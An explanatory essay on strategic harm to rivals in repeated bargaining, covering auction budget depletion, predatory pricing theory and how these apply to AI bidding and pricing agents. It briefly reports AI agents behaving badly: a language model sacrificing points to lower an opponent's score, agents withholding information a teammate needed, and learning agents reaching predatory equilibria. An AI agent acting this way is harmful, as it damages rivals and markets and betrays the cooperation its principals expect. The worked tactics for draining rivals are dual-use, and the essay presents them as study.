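# Strategic harm to rivals' resources by AI agents in repeated bargaining and markets

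## What it means to harm a rival's resources

Strategic harm means reducing a rival's resources, or its chance of survival, because this raises one's own payoff later. It can arise among parties who meet more than once, such as firms in a market, bidders in a series of auctions, or negotiators who will deal with each other again. The best-known example in economics is predatory pricing, where a firm cuts its prices to ruin a competitor and raises them afterwards. The concern now extends to software, because people let programs set prices, place bids and bargain for them.

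A small auction shows how a bidder can gain by depleting a rival's budget. An auctioneer sells two items in turn, raising the price of each until only one bidder is left. Bidder A has 10 to spend, bidder B has 6, and each knows the other's budget. B badly wants both items, while A badly wants the second and has no use for the first. If A sits out the first sale, B takes that item for next to nothing and keeps almost all of its 6, so A must pay about 6 to win the second. If A instead bids in the first sale until the price nears 4 and then drops out, B pays about 4 and has 2 left, so A wins the second item for about 2 and saves about 4.

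A can do this without risking the second item while the price is below 4. If B lets A win the first item at a little under 4, A still has a little over 6, enough to outbid B again, and B ends up with nothing. So B does better to keep bidding. Above 4, A risks losing the second item, because B could let A win the first and then outbid A, who would have less money left. *Sequential Auctions of Identical Items with Budget-Constrained Bidders* (Huang, Devanur and Malec, 2012) solves a version with sealed bids in which both bidders want as many items as they can get. With these budgets, the prices are again 4 and 2.

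### Four conditions

Strategic harm needs four things. Take any one of them out of the example and A has no reason to touch the first item.

1. The rounds are linked. A and B meet again at the second sale. If B were going home after the first, its empty purse would be of no use to A.
2. Resources carry over. Whatever B spends on the first item is missing at the second. A sponsor who topped B's budget back up to 6 between the sales would undo A's work.
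3. One agent can reduce another's resources. A's bidding moves the price B pays. If the seller had posted a fixed price, A could not have changed it.
4. A weaker rival is worth something later. B is the only other bidder for the item A wants. With a third bidder waiting who also had 10, draining B would gain A nothing.

Money is the simplest resource, but know-how is another. *Sacrifice tests for predation in a dynamic pricing model* (Besanko, Doraszelski and Kryukov, 2019) models a market in which every sale teaches a firm to produce more cheaply, so a firm that takes a sale from its rival also keeps the rival's costs up. In the extreme case, the rival exits the market permanently. Strategic harm is predation when an agent gives up profit now (the sacrifice) to push a rival out and earns extra profit once the rival has gone (the recoupment). A's bid is not predation, because A gave up nothing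 and B is still in the market, though with less money.

### The language of repeated games

Game theorists call a situation a game when each party's result depends on what the others do. In a repeated game, the same players meet round after round, and each can respond to what happened before. For example, two petrol stations on opposite sides of a road are playing a repeated game if each sets its price every morning after seeing what the other charged the day before.

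The state is everything carried over from earlier rounds that affects the next one. In the auction it is the pair of budgets, 10 and 6 before the first sale and 10 and 2 after it. A plain repeated game has no state, since every round starts afresh. A game whose state changes with the players' actions is called a stochastic game or Markov game, and it is the standard framework in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019), a survey of programs that learn alongside one another. Strategic harm requires a stochastic game because it works by changing the state.

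A strategy, which researchers who train programs call a policy, is a complete rule for what to do in every situation that might come up, whereas a move is a single action, such as a bid of 4. One strategy for A is to keep bidding until the price reaches the difference between the players' budgets, then save the rest of its budget for the last item.

An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. In the sealed-bid auction that Huang and colleagues solve, B cannot do better than pay 4 for the first item, given what A will do, and A cannot do better than let B have it at that price. They also require the equilibrium to be subgame perfect, meaning that each player's plan must be sensible from every point the game could reach. This rules out threats that nobody would carry out. A's threat to take the first item is credible because,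 in their version, A would willingly buy it at any price under 4 and then buy the second as well.

The discount factor is the weight, between 0 and 1, that a player gives to the next round's payoff compared with this round's. At 0.9, a saving of 4 in the next round is worth 3.6 now, and at 0.5 it is worth 2. If harming B had reduced A's payoff this round by 3, a patient A with a discount factor of 0.9 would still have done it, but an impatient A with a factor of 0.5 would not.

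Add up everything a player expects from all later rounds, given the present state, and the result is its continuation value. Huang and colleagues write the value to A of losing the current item when B pays *p* for it as

L(*p*) = U(A's budget, B's budget − *p*),

where U is what the remaining sales are worth to A. They prove that L never falls as *p* rises. With one sale left, each unit B has overpaid is a unit A saves: A finishes with 8 in hand if B paid 4 for the first item, and with 4 if B got it free.

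### Two kinds of agent

A learning agent is a program that improves its strategy by trial and reward, a method called reinforcement learning. In *Algorithmic Predation* (2025), for example, simulated firms set prices against one another over many rounds, receive their profits as reward, and adjust their pricing rules until they can't easily find better ones. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a textbook-length overview, describes two ways an agent can deal with rivals whose policies it does not know. It can learn what they do, or it can treat them as part of its environment. An agent that does the second could learn to drain a rival's resources without representing the rival at all, because it would only have learned that certain bids tend to come before wins at low prices.

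A language-model agent is a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text, that acts over many steps through tools, messages and decisions. A developer might give one a bank balance, a bidding tool and a sentence telling it to maximise profit. Such an agent has usually been told to pursue the game's payoff rather than trained on it, and the difference is visible in its behaviour. The experiments in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) gave models a choice between an option better for themselves and one better for the group. Anthropic's models Fable and Opus identified the privately better option every time the experimenters asked. Fable still chose the group's option in 97.9% of the cases where it left the model worse off, and Opus did so in 46.3%. I would not expect that from an agent trained to convergence on the payoff.

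### One bid, five explanations

Suppose an observer sees only that A bid on an item it did not need and that B paid 4 for it. At least five explanations fit, and the observer can distinguish them only when something in the set-up changes.

| Explanation | What A is after | What would stop A bidding |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strategic harm | A cheaper second item | Refilling B's budget before the second sale |
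| Spite | B's loss | A high enough cost to A |
| Punishment | Better conduct from B | B's return to the agreement |
| Competition | The first item | A price above what the item is worth to A |
| Mistake | Nothing the bid can bring | A clear explanation of the rules |

Spite is harm for its own sake. Kimbrough and Reiss (2012), in *Measuring the Distribution of Spitefulness*, designed an auction experiment that rules out most other motives. Participants placed first bids in sixteen auctions where the winner paid the second-highest bid and losers could buy an identical item afterwards at a fixed price. Before the final bids, the experimenters announced the highest bid so far, so anyone who had given up on winning could raise the winner's price to just below that bid at no risk. Participants could not tell whether a rival had done this to them, which rules out payback. The experimenters also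 collected all the first bids before giving any results, so nobody could use harm to teach others to bid lower. Of 45 participants, 13 did the greatest possible harm at least half the time, and 14 did none at least half the time.

Causing that harm required no sacrifice, but in *Investigating the effects of social information on spite in an online game* (Watson, Morgan and colleagues, 2024), 346 participants had to give up one point for every three they took from a partner. They could also give points at the same rate, and they tended to give rather than take. So a taste for harm is real, but it seems to depend a good deal on what people must give up to cause harm and on their other options.

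Outside the laboratory, spite and strategic harm are harder to tell apart. In Israel's 2020 auction of 5G radio spectrum, the Cellcom group paid 30% more than the Pelephone group for an inferior bundle, and Cellcom's chief executive said of the other bidders that "they chose to hurt us". Aradhye, Lagziel and Solan (2025) open *Mechanism Design with Spiteful Agents* with this case. Their spiteful bidder maximises its own payoff first and then, among equally good options, picks one that leaves others worse off. They add that such preferences are natural where bidders compete outside the auction, as phone companies do. A company that overpays for spectrum may have less to spend on its network, and a rival that pushed up the price for that reason was not being spiteful.

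An agent can gain from harming a rival even if there is no later round. In the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives*, Caspar Oesterheld considers tournaments that rank strategies by total score. An entrant that can lower an opponent's score by 100 points without lowering its own should do so, because the opponent may then rank below it. The gain comes from the scoring rule, and experimenters can create it by accident when they rank agents against the opponents they play. In *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton worry that selecting AI systems on relative performance could give them a lasting preference for others' losses.

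Punishment is harder to distinguish from strategic harm, since it also aims at a later benefit. Watson and colleagues separate the two by motive. A punisher harms the target to change what it does next, while an agent doing strategic harm benefits from the target having fewer resources, even if the target's behaviour stays the same. If B had broken a promise to leave the second item to A, A might run up the price to make B keep its word next time, and would have no reason to continue once B complied. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) put language models in a ten-round group game where players could pay to fine one another. The model with 32 billion parameters aimed its fines at low contributors, as one would expect from punishment.

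A single exchange rarely shows why an agent harmed a rival. *neuralFOMO* (2025) includes a transcript in which Qwen-3-30B, a language model, gives up four points to lower an opponent's score. The paper classifies this as spite, but the model had been cooperating until the opponent made an aggressive move, so retaliation explains the choice about as well.

Strategic harm is hardest to distinguish from ordinary competition, which also leaves rivals poorer. Bolton, Brodley and Riordan, in *Predatory Pricing*, call price cuts "the hallmark of competition" and define a predatory one as a cut that is profitable only because of the market power gained by eliminating or disciplining a rival. Besanko and colleagues apply the same idea as a "but-for" test, under which an act is predatory if it would not have been worth doing without its effect on the rival's chance of exit. In the auction, the equivalent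 test is whether A's bid would be worth making if it had no effect on B's budget. A has no use for the first item, so its bid fails the test at any price. If the item were worth 3 to A, bidding up to 3 would be competition and bidding from 3 to 4 would be strategic harm.

In real markets, a firm's motive to help itself is rarely so easy to separate from its motive to harm a rival. In the model of Besanko and colleagues, a firm that wins a sale with a low price gains experience that lowers its future costs. The sale also denies the rival that experience. They separate the two motives mathematically and still find "much latitude" in where to draw the line. Any version of the test depends on the gain the agent could expect when it acted, so a plan can be strategic even if it fails.

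A rival's loss is weak evidence of strategy on its own, because agents can also harm one another by mistake or by doing nothing. Mistakes are the easiest explanation to rule out, provided the experimenter checks for them. A player who misreads the rules may overbid without any strategic motive, and the comprehension questions in the moral-hazard experiments help detect this. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative* (2026), language-model agents instructed to maximise the group's revenue sometimes withheld information that a teammate needed, even though they would have lost nothing by sending it. They gained nothing from the teammate's loss.

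### Kinds of evidence

Theorists can write down the players, budgets and rules and solve for the equilibrium to find when a player gains by harming a rival. This gives exact thresholds, such as the 4 in the auction. The result holds for the players in the model, who know each other's budgets and never make mistakes. Theorists cannot use it to predict how a particular program or company will behave.

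Controlled experiments can show whether AI agents harm rivals' resources, and whether they do so for later gain. An experimenter can refill the rival's budget, cancel the last round or hide the rival's balance, and see whether the harm stops. Experimenters can test remedies the same way. But the experimenter chooses the game, and an agent that drains its rival's resources in a simulation with two firms and a fixed end date may not do so in a market with dozens of competitors and legal scrutiny.

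Field data can show whether harm happens outside the laboratory, with real money at stake. But researchers usually can't observe motive or what would have happened otherwise, and the sample is seldom representative. Studies of predatory pricing, for example, have relied heavily on court cases. Bolton and colleagues note that this leaves out cases that settled, rivals who gave in or sold out before anyone sued, and suits that nobody brought because no economic theory yet supported them.

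## Economic theory: when ruining a rival pays

Bidder A drained B's budget without giving anything up, but a firm that tries to ruin a competitor by cutting its prices usually loses money first and may never get it back. Economists have argued since the 1950s about whether any sensible firm would take that risk. Most of the argument concerns a few quantities that can be combined in one inequality.

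### Sacrifice against recoupment

Let *s* be the profit a firm gives up in each round of preying, *g* the extra profit it earns in each round after the rival's exit, and *p* the probability that preying causes the exit. The firm preys for *k* rounds and, if the rival leaves, collects the extra profit for *n* rounds. With a discount factor of δ, preying pays when

*s*(1 + δ + … + δᵏ⁻¹) < *p* × *g*(δᵏ + … + δᵏ⁺ⁿ⁻¹).

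The left side is the discounted sacrifice. The right side is the discounted recoupment, multiplied by the chance of getting it.

A firm might normally earn 10 a round, but −5 while preying and 22 once its rival is gone. Each round of preying costs it 15, the 5 it loses plus the 10 it would have earned, so two rounds cost 30. After the rival exits, the firm earns 12 a round more than usual and, ignoring discounting, needs three rounds to recover the 30. If the rival leaves only half the time, the gain averages 6 a round, so the firm breaks even after five rounds and comes out ahead after six.

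Discounting makes this much harder, because the sacrifice comes first.

| Discount factor | Rounds to recoup if exit is certain | Rounds to recoup if exit has a chance of one half |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 4 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 6 | never |
| 0.5 | never | never |

"Never" means that even a permanent monopoly would not make up for the firm's sacrifice. With a discount factor of 0.8 and a 50% chance that the rival exits, the extra profit from all later rounds is worth 19.2 today, less than the 27 the firm gives up.

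*p* counts only the exits that preying causes, so it is easy to overstate. If the rival had a 30% chance of failing anyway and preying raises this to 50%, *p* is 0.2. Without discounting, the firm in the example would then need thirteen rounds to recoup.

### Why not buy the rival?

For decades the standard example of predation was Standard Oil, John D. Rockefeller's refining company, which the US Supreme Court broke up in 1911. McGee (1958), in *Predatory Price Cutting*, argued that the usual account of its predation made little economic sense and had little support in the trial record.

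McGee's main point was that a firm able to ruin a rival could do better by buying it. Suppose the firm in the example has a ten-round horizon and is sure to drive the rival out in two. If it fights, it earns 12 a round for the remaining eight rounds, less the sacrifice of 30, for a net gain of 66. If it buys the rival at the outset, it earns 12 a round for all ten rounds, or 120, less the purchase price. The firm therefore prefers to buy at any price below 54. The rival should accept any price above zero, because it otherwise faces two rounds of losses and then nothing. Both sides gain from a deal because a price war destroys money they could have shared.

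McGee also gave reasons to doubt that the war would go this well. They bear on each quantity in the inequality:

- The sacrifice is larger than it looks. To push the market price down, the predator has to serve the customers it lures away. With 75% of the market and the same unit costs as its rivals, it sells three times as much as all of them together and loses about three times as much.
- Exit is less likely than it looks. Rivals can close temporarily, leave the predator with all the loss-making business, and reopen when it raises its prices.
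- Recoupment may not last. Bankruptcy leaves a refinery standing, and someone else can buy and run it once prices recover. Skilled managers and engineers can come back too.

The story is also circular because it assumes the predator already has monopoly profits to cover its losses, but Standard had only about 10% of the refining business in 1870. It grew by buying other firms, 223 by the government's count, including 123 refineries, and it commonly took the former owners in as shareholders. McGee checked the trial record for testimony on every refinery that Standard was known to have bought and found few specific references to price cutting. This is reasonable evidence about how Standard grew, though a trial record contains only what the lawyers and witnesses chose to bring up.

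The article became very influential. Dalton and Esposito (2007) write in *Predatory Price Cutting and Standard Oil* that it appears to be a foundation of the Supreme Court's later position on predatory pricing.

The argument for buying has two weak points. The first, which McGee conceded with the qualifier "unless there are legal restraints", is that the law may prevent the purchase. Competition authorities can now block a merger that would create a monopoly, and a firm that can't buy its rival must either fight it or coexist with it.

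The other is that the rival's sale price depends on what happens if it refuses to sell. In the example, the rival accepts a low offer only because it expects to be ruined, so a believable threat of predation is worth money to the buyer even if no price war starts. McGee doubted that a price war would lower the purchase price enough to cover its cost, and suggested checking what predators had paid. Bolton and colleagues point to the American Tobacco Company, which secretly controlled supposedly independent firms and used their low prices to make rivals sell out cheaply.

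### The long purse and the lender

A rival that is losing money stays in the market until its reserves run out. If it loses 5 a round and has 10, it lasts two rounds. The predator wins if its own reserves can cover its own losses for more rounds than that. By McGee's figures, a firm with 75% of the market would need more than three times the reserves of all its rivals combined.

Lester Telser analysed the long purse in 1966 and found a problem that economists still discuss. A rival with a sound business should be able to borrow. Suppose a bank lends the rival another 40. The rival can now last ten rounds, the predator's sacrifice rises from 30 to 150, and recoupment takes thirteen rounds instead of three. A predator that can see this will not start the war, and the rival will never have to spend the loan. So if everyone is rational and well informed, the size of the predator's purse makes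 no difference. Bolton and colleagues report that, for this reason, economists have largely given up the simple long-purse theory.

Firms do run out of credit. *A Theory of Predation Based on Agency Problems in Financial Contracting* (Bolton and Scharfstein, 1990) explains why a sensible investor might cut off a sound firm. An investor cannot see how well a manager is running the business, and the manager may take excessive risks, work too little or hide profits. Investors usually protect themselves by releasing money in stages and stopping if early results are poor. But a rival that knows this can make the results poor by cutting its own prices.

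The investor would like to write a contract that stops funding when poor results come from bad management and continues it when they come from predation. Bolton and colleagues explain that this rarely works because investors, as outsiders to the market, may not be able to tell the two causes apart. The firm can also manipulate its accounts, and proving predation in court is slow, costly and uncertain.

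The investor can make predation less attractive by sometimes renewing the funding after a bad start. Suppose the predator in the example expects six rounds of recoupment, worth 72. If the investor always withdraws after a bad start, *p* is 1 and the predator is willing to sacrifice 30. If the investor renews the funding 60% of the time, *p* falls to 0.4, the expected recoupment falls to 28.8 and preying no longer pays. But a manager who wastes the money then also has a 60% chance of getting more. The best contract in Bolton and Scharfstein's analysis balances deterring the rival against disciplining the manager, so an investor may knowingly leave a firm somewhat exposed to predation.

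Bolton and colleagues analyse a cable television case from Sacramento, California, that closely fits the theory. An entrant with $6 million of outside finance laid cable past 5,000 homes, planning to expand gradually across a market of 400,000. The incumbent monopolist cut the price of basic service there to $1 a month for customers reluctant to sign up with it, and offered free colour televisions to people who had already signed with the entrant. The entrant needed 25–30% of the homes to break even but got only 170. It stopped connecting new customers after eight months and eventually closed its cable system. In internal memos, the incumbent assessed the wealth of the entrant's two main investors and discussed sending a message to the entrant's bankers.

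The incumbent spent about $1 million on the campaign and estimated that it had avoided losses of $16.5 million a year. On those figures, a 6% chance of success would have justified the expense within one year. One year's savings also covered the combined cost of the campaign and the $12 million settlement of the entrant's lawsuit. The campaign cost little because the incumbent cut prices in one district while protecting its profits across the whole city, whereas McGee's predator loses money on its entire share of the market.

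The case is less conclusive about cause. It settled during trial, so no court decided whether the price cuts had driven the entrant out. Credit was also tightening, which might explain the exit, but a lawyer and an expert witness from the case told Bolton and colleagues that the tightening had come later.

Bolton and colleagues also answer McGee's point about the surviving refinery. The bankrupt firm's equipment may not be enough for a new owner to run a viable business, and lenders may be reluctant to finance that owner after seeing the last one go bankrupt.

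A predator can push a rival out without exhausting the rival's money, by spoiling the information the rival relies on. For example, a company might test a new product in one city to learn how well it would sell at normal prices. An incumbent can secretly offer discounts there, which makes demand for the new product look weak, or cut prices openly, which prevents the company from learning anything useful from the test. In either case the company may abandon the product with its reserves intact, and the incumbent has had to cut prices in only one city.

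### Deterring the next rival

In Sacramento, no one else tried to enter the market after the incumbent had beaten two entrants. If that is partly because of how it treated those two, its sacrifice in one district also protected it from firms that had not yet appeared. Game theorists found this idea surprisingly hard to justify.

Reinhard Selten set out the problem in 1978. A chain store has a branch in each of 20 towns, and each town has one possible competitor. The competitors decide in turn whether to enter, and each knows what happened in the earlier towns. If a competitor stays out, it gets 1 and the chain gets 5. If it enters, the chain can share the market, which gives them 2 each, or start a price war, which gives them 0 each.

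In the only subgame-perfect equilibrium, every competitor enters and the chain never fights. In the last town, no later competitor remains to deter, so the chain does better to share, and the twentieth competitor knows this and enters. Since the outcome in town 20 doesn't depend on town 19, fighting in town 19 achieves nothing, so the chain shares there too and the nineteenth competitor enters. The same reasoning works back to the first town, and the chain would share even if it had fought every competitor so far. Yet it would earn 85 if fighting the first three competitors frightened off the other seventeen, compared with 40 from sharing every town. Selten doubted that well-informed people would follow the equilibrium and called the result a paradox.

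The separation of the towns matters because a fight in one does not make the next competitor poorer. When the same rival comes back weaker, harming it can be profitable even if the predator gains no reputation, because the predator benefits from facing a weaker rival even in the final round. A gains this way in the two-item auction, and learning agents in *Algorithmic Predation* reached predatory equilibria in games with a known last round.

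Two papers published together in 1982 showed that Selten's result depends on the competitors being completely certain about the chain. Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, added slight doubt about the players' payoffs. The competitors might suspect, for instance, that the chain gains from fighting.

With Selten's payoffs, a competitor stays out if it thinks the chance of a price war is more than one half. Call *q* the probability it gives to facing a chain that always fights. In the last town an ordinary chain shares the market, so the competitor stays out only if *q* is above 1/2. In the town before, an ordinary chain sometimes fights, because a fight makes the last competitor more likely to think the chain always fights. In equilibrium it fights just often enough that a fight raises the last competitor's *q* to exactly 1/2. The total chance of a fight is then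 2*q*, so the second-last competitor stays out if *q* is above 1/4.

Each additional town halves the threshold, so with ten towns left it is 1/1,024. A suspicion of one in a thousand is therefore enough to keep out the first eleven competitors, even though the chain is almost certainly an ordinary one that would prefer to share. The twelfth competitor enters and faces about a one in four chance of a price war. If the chain ever shares, it loses its reputation and every later competitor enters.

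Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, built McGee's objection into their model by assuming that an established firm always earns less by preying on a given entrant than by sharing that market. Entrants think the firm is probably maximising its profit but allow a small chance that it follows a rule, such as always preying. Milgrom and Roberts prove that the model has only one equilibrium in which every player acts rationally at each stage. In that equilibrium, the established firm preys on early entrants, so a firm enters early only if the market is attractive enough to be worth a price war. The established firm starts sharing markets as the end of the game approaches.

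In their model, the predator can succeed without driving anyone out, by making entry less rewarding than the entrant's other uses of its money. Recoupment in the inequality can therefore come from deterring potential rivals, even in markets where nobody has cut a price.

A firm would sacrifice more for such a reputation if it could use it more often. Suppose the firm earns 1 a round in an unchallenged market and 0 in a shared one, and a single price war would scare off every later entrant. The firm would then accept a loss of up to δ/(1 − δ), which is 9 when the discount factor δ is 0.9 and 1 when it is 0.5.

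Milgrom and Roberts also found that as the entrants' doubts become very small, predation becomes very rare, but its deterrent effect does not vanish. A market could therefore have hardly any price wars even though the threat of one keeps competitors away, which makes the theory hard to test with field data. They mention the price wars that followed Procter & Gamble's introduction of Folger's coffee in the eastern United States, where it competed with Maxwell House, and suggest that these may have been central to Procter & Gamble's decision not to enter New York City. The example is plausible, but the company could have had other reasons for staying out.

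The result also depends on what the entrants suspect, which Milgrom and Roberts assume rather than explain. Suspecting that the chain may be a natural fighter deters them, but they might behave quite differently if they were unsure about something else.

### Raising rivals' costs

In 1983, Steven Salop and David Scheffman described a way to harm rivals that avoids most of the difficulties discussed so far. A firm can try to raise its rivals' costs without changing its own prices.

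Suppose a large firm makes a product for 6 a unit. Its smaller rivals spend 8 a unit and, because they compete with one another, sell at 8. The large firm matches that price and earns 2 on each of 100 units, or 200 a round. It then signs an exclusive contract with the cheapest supplier of an ingredient, so its rivals have to buy elsewhere. Their cost and price both rise to 9. The large firm can now charge 9 as well and earn 300 a round, assuming customers buy as much as before. It could pay the supplier almost 100 a round for the contract and still earn more than it did before.

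A measure that raises the firm's own costs can also be profitable if it raises its rivals' costs more. If a new safety rule raised the rivals' cost by 1 and the large firm's by 0.40, the large firm would still gain 60 a round. Salop and Scheffman's condition is roughly that the market price must rise by more than the firm's average cost at its original output.

This route needs little or no sacrifice and no large cash reserves, since the firm profits as soon as its rivals' prices go up. The rivals don't have to leave the market either, because the large firm benefits when their high costs keep the price high. McGee's points about reopened refineries and patient victims therefore mostly don't apply here. The main obstacles are that the supplier will want compensation for losing the rivals' business, the rivals may offer it more to refuse, and customers may buy less at a price of 9.

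Standard Oil may have done something closer to this than to cutting prices. McGee left out the rebates that railways gave the company, treating them as a separate subject. A rebate that only one refiner receives leaves the others with higher freight costs. Bolton and colleagues cite a later re-examination of the case that found Standard had used predatory tactics against its rivals, though not necessarily predatory pricing.

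### From firms to software

These models describe firms that can borrow, merge and change their plans. A program that sets prices or places bids may be unable to do any of these things. Applying the models to software is therefore an inference, and it depends on how the agent's principal (the person or company it acts for) has set it up.

**Budgets and borrowing.** Telser's difficulty was that a sound rival could get credit. An agent with a fixed budget and no way to ask for more cannot, which suggests that the simple long-purse theory applies to it. A predator that knows the agent's balance and its loss per round can calculate in advance how long the war will last, so *p* is close to 1. A fixed budget also limits an agent that preys. If it loses 5 a round and holds only 8, it can't complete two rounds of preying, however much it would gain afterwards. A tight budget is less of an obstacle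 to raising rivals' costs, so an agent that can't afford a price war might buy scarce supplies instead.

A principal can always give its agent more money, but it would then probably face the lender's problem from Bolton and Scharfstein, because an agent with a bad strategy and an agent under attack can end up with the same balance. A principal has some advantages over a bank, since it can read the agent's records and run the same agent against other opponents. The financial models don't show whether that is enough to tell the two cases apart.

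**Alternatives to a price war.** An agent that can change prices but can't sign a merger does not have McGee's cheaper option, so it would compare predation only with peaceful competition and might choose predation where its owner would have bought the rival. However, easy re-entry makes predation less profitable. Restarting a program costs much less than reopening a refinery, so the predator should have little time to recoup its losses unless the rival has also lost something hard to replace, such as its customers or its licence.

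Selten's chain cannot deter entry because it cannot commit to fighting in the last town. A program could make that commitment. If competitors can inspect its code and know that nobody will change it, a rule of fighting every entrant would keep them all out, even if they had no doubt about the chain's motives. The chain would then earn 5 in each of the 20 towns.

This conclusion is less secure than it sounds, because the operator has a reason to replace the program as soon as someone enters. A competitor could also commit first to entering whatever happens, and the chain would then lose 2 in every town if it stuck to its rule. Language-model agents are further from the ideal, because nobody can reliably work out a neural network's policy from its internal numbers. Competitors would have to judge such an agent by its past conduct and, if they could see them, its instructions.

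Kreps's *Corporate Culture and Economic Theory* (1990) distinguished the identity that holds a reputation from the individual who acts under it. A company's name can keep a reputation after its founders have left. By extension, a rival that has dealt with one copy of an agent may draw conclusions about every other copy. In the chain-store calculation, each extra town halves the suspicion needed for deterrence, so an agent with a thousand copies in a thousand markets might need very little suspicion to deter its rivals.

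However, the gains would have to go to whoever pays for the price war. If one operator runs all the copies, it loses money in the market where it fights and collects the benefit in the others. If the copies work for different customers, the one that fights loses money for its own principal while the rest profit from the reputation. A copy that cares only about its own principal's profit would have no reason to fight on the others' behalf, and little reason to worry that sharing a market might ruin the reputation for them.

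## Auction theory: exhausting a rival's budget

Unlike a predator in a price war, a bidder loses nothing by driving up the price of an item that a rival then buys. A bidder can therefore harm a rival cheaply over a series of auctions, and in simple cases theorists have worked out exactly how much harm is possible.

When an auctioneer sells a single item, the losing bidders gain nothing if the winner pays more. But if the same bidders will then compete for another item with their remaining money, each extra dollar the winner pays now can lower the next price by a dollar. Benoît and Krishna (1999), in *Multiple-Object Auctions with Budget Constrained Bidders*, liken bidding up the price a rival pays to raising a rival's costs.

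Carolyn Pitchik and Andrew Schotter analysed the two-item problem for two bidders who know each other's budgets in *Budget Constrained Sequential Auctions* (1986). They then tested the theory in a laboratory and reported in *Perfect Equilibria in Budget-Constrained Sequential Auctions* (1988) that budgets changed how people bid, and that an equilibrium robust to small mistakes generally predicted the prices well. This is good evidence that bidders respond to budgets, though a price alone can't show why the loser bid as high as it did. Benoît and Krishna extended the analysis to more than two bidders and to items that are worth more together than apart. Huang and colleagues extended it to any number of identical items, and cite signs that search advertisers try to exhaust each other's budgets.

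### Ten against six

As before, A has 10 and B has 6, but both now want as many items as they can get. The auctioneer sells two identical items one after the other by sealed bid, and the higher bidder for each pays what it bid. The bidders care about leftover money only when comparing outcomes that give them the same number of items.

In the second sale, the bidder with more money left wins and pays what the other has left. Each bidder can therefore work out how a price of *p* in the first sale would affect the second.

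Suppose A has a budget of 10, B has a budget of 6, and two items are sold one after the other. If A buys the first item for less than 4, it has more than 6 left and wins the second item too. If A pays more than 4, B can outbid it for the second. If B buys the first item at *p*, A gets the second for 6 − *p*, which is all B has left, and finishes with 4 + *p*. So A wants the first item at any price below 4. Above 4, A gets one item either way and finishes with more money if B buys first.

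B can't afford to win both items. If A buys the first for less than 4, B gets nothing. If A pays a price *p* above 4, B gets the second item for 10 − *p* and gains *p* − 4. If B buys the first item at *p*, it gains 6 − *p*. So B wants the first item at any price up to 5, where it gains 1 either way.

Huang and colleagues call these limits, 4 for A and 5 for B, the bidders' critical prices. B has the higher limit, so it wins the first item by bidding a hair more than A's 4. It has 2 left, and A buys the second item for 2 and finishes with 8. Neither bidder can do better by changing its first bid alone:

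- If B bids less than 4, A buys the first item for 4 and they both have 6 for the second. B then has an even chance of getting an item and would spend everything on it, whereas it could have had one for certain with 2 to spare.
- If B bids more than it has to, it pays more for the same item.
- If A outbids B, it pays just over 4 and B takes the second item. A finishes with one item and about 6, rather than one item and 8.
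- If A bids less than 4, B's sealed bid still wins and A's result is the same.

A's bid of 4 still matters, because B would not offer 4 if it expected a lower bid. If A had stayed out and B had known it, the prices would have been 0 and 6. Pushing up the first price is therefore worth 4 to A, as in the opening example, and costs B 4.

The seller collects 6 in both cases. Benoît and Krishna explain that the two prices add up to the first winner's budget when each bidder wins one item and the first winner's remaining money sets the second price. So the seller would like the richer bidder to buy first. If A had paid just over 4 for the first item and B had bought the second for just under 6, the seller would have collected 10.

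These budgets fall into the middle one of three cases that Huang and colleagues derive for two items. If A always has 10, the cases look like this:

| B's budget | First item | Second item | A's saving on the second item from pushing up the first price |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | A pays 4 | A pays 4 | None, because A buys both |
| 6 | B pays 4 | A pays 2 | 4 |
| 8 | B pays 4 | A pays 4 | 4 |

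If B's budget is below 5, B cannot stop A from buying everything. If it is between 5 and about 6.7, A can push the first price up to the gap between the two budgets. Above that, A can push the price up to half of B's budget, which is more than the gap. If B has 8, for example, A's bid of 4 for the first item is credible because A ends up with one item and 6 left whether it wins the first item for 4 or lets B have it and buys the second for 4.

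### Any number of items

Draining a rival's budget is worth more when more items remain to be sold. Suppose the auctioneer sells three items and B has only 4. In Huang and colleagues' solution, B buys the first item for 2.5 and A buys the other two for 1.5 each. If B had got the first item free, A would have paid 4 for each of the others. Each unit B spends on the first item saves A one unit on each later item, so A saves 5 in total.

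Huang and colleagues prove three things about auctions of this kind with any number of items.

**Shares.** Each bidder wins a share of the items roughly in proportion to its budget. If A has budget *a* and wins *m* items, while B has budget *b* and wins *n*, then

*n*/(*m* + 1) < *b*/*a* < (*n* + 1)/*m*.

With ten items for sale and budgets of 10 for A and 6 for B, A wins six items and B wins four. B can guarantee its four by bidding 1.5 every time, because A can afford only six items at that price. A can guarantee its six by bidding 10/6, or about 1.67, because B can afford only three items at that price, which leaves seven for A, enough for the six it can afford. Depleting a rival's budget therefore changes what the bidders pay but not how many items each one gets.

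One bidder wins all its items first, and the other then wins the rest. The order depends on each bidder's budget divided by one more than the number of items it will win. The bidder with the larger result waits and buys cheaply at the end. In the ten-item auction, the results are 10/7 for A and 6/5 for B, so B buys the first four items and A the last six.

Sometimes the poorer bidder waits while the richer one buys first. With three items and budgets of 10 and 9.5, the richer bidder buys the first two for 4.5 and 4, and the poorer bidder then buys the last for 1.5. The poorer bidder can push up the first two prices because the richer bidder has to spread its budget over both items. A larger budget is less of an advantage here than in a price war, where all that matters is who runs out of money first.

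In Huang and colleagues' model, prices never rise from one item to the next. Researchers had already seen falling prices in experiments and real auctions, and had explained them by uncertainty about how many items would come up, by risk aversion, or by bidders valuing each extra item less. Huang and colleagues show that budgets alone can produce the pattern. Falling prices are weak evidence of depletion in any particular auction, since all these explanations predict them.

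The proof starts with one item and adds one more at a time. At each step, the bidder with the higher critical price wins at the other's critical price. Huang and colleagues show that this is an equilibrium, and the only subgame-perfect one that survives when bidders can make small mistakes.

These results assume exactly two bidders, identical items, a known number of sales, and complete information about budgets and values. They also assume that bidders value the items far more than money. With ten items, each must be worth more than 1,024 times either bidder's budget. Few companies value anything that highly relative to their budgets, but a program with a fixed budget and an instruction to win as many items as it can comes close to meeting this condition.

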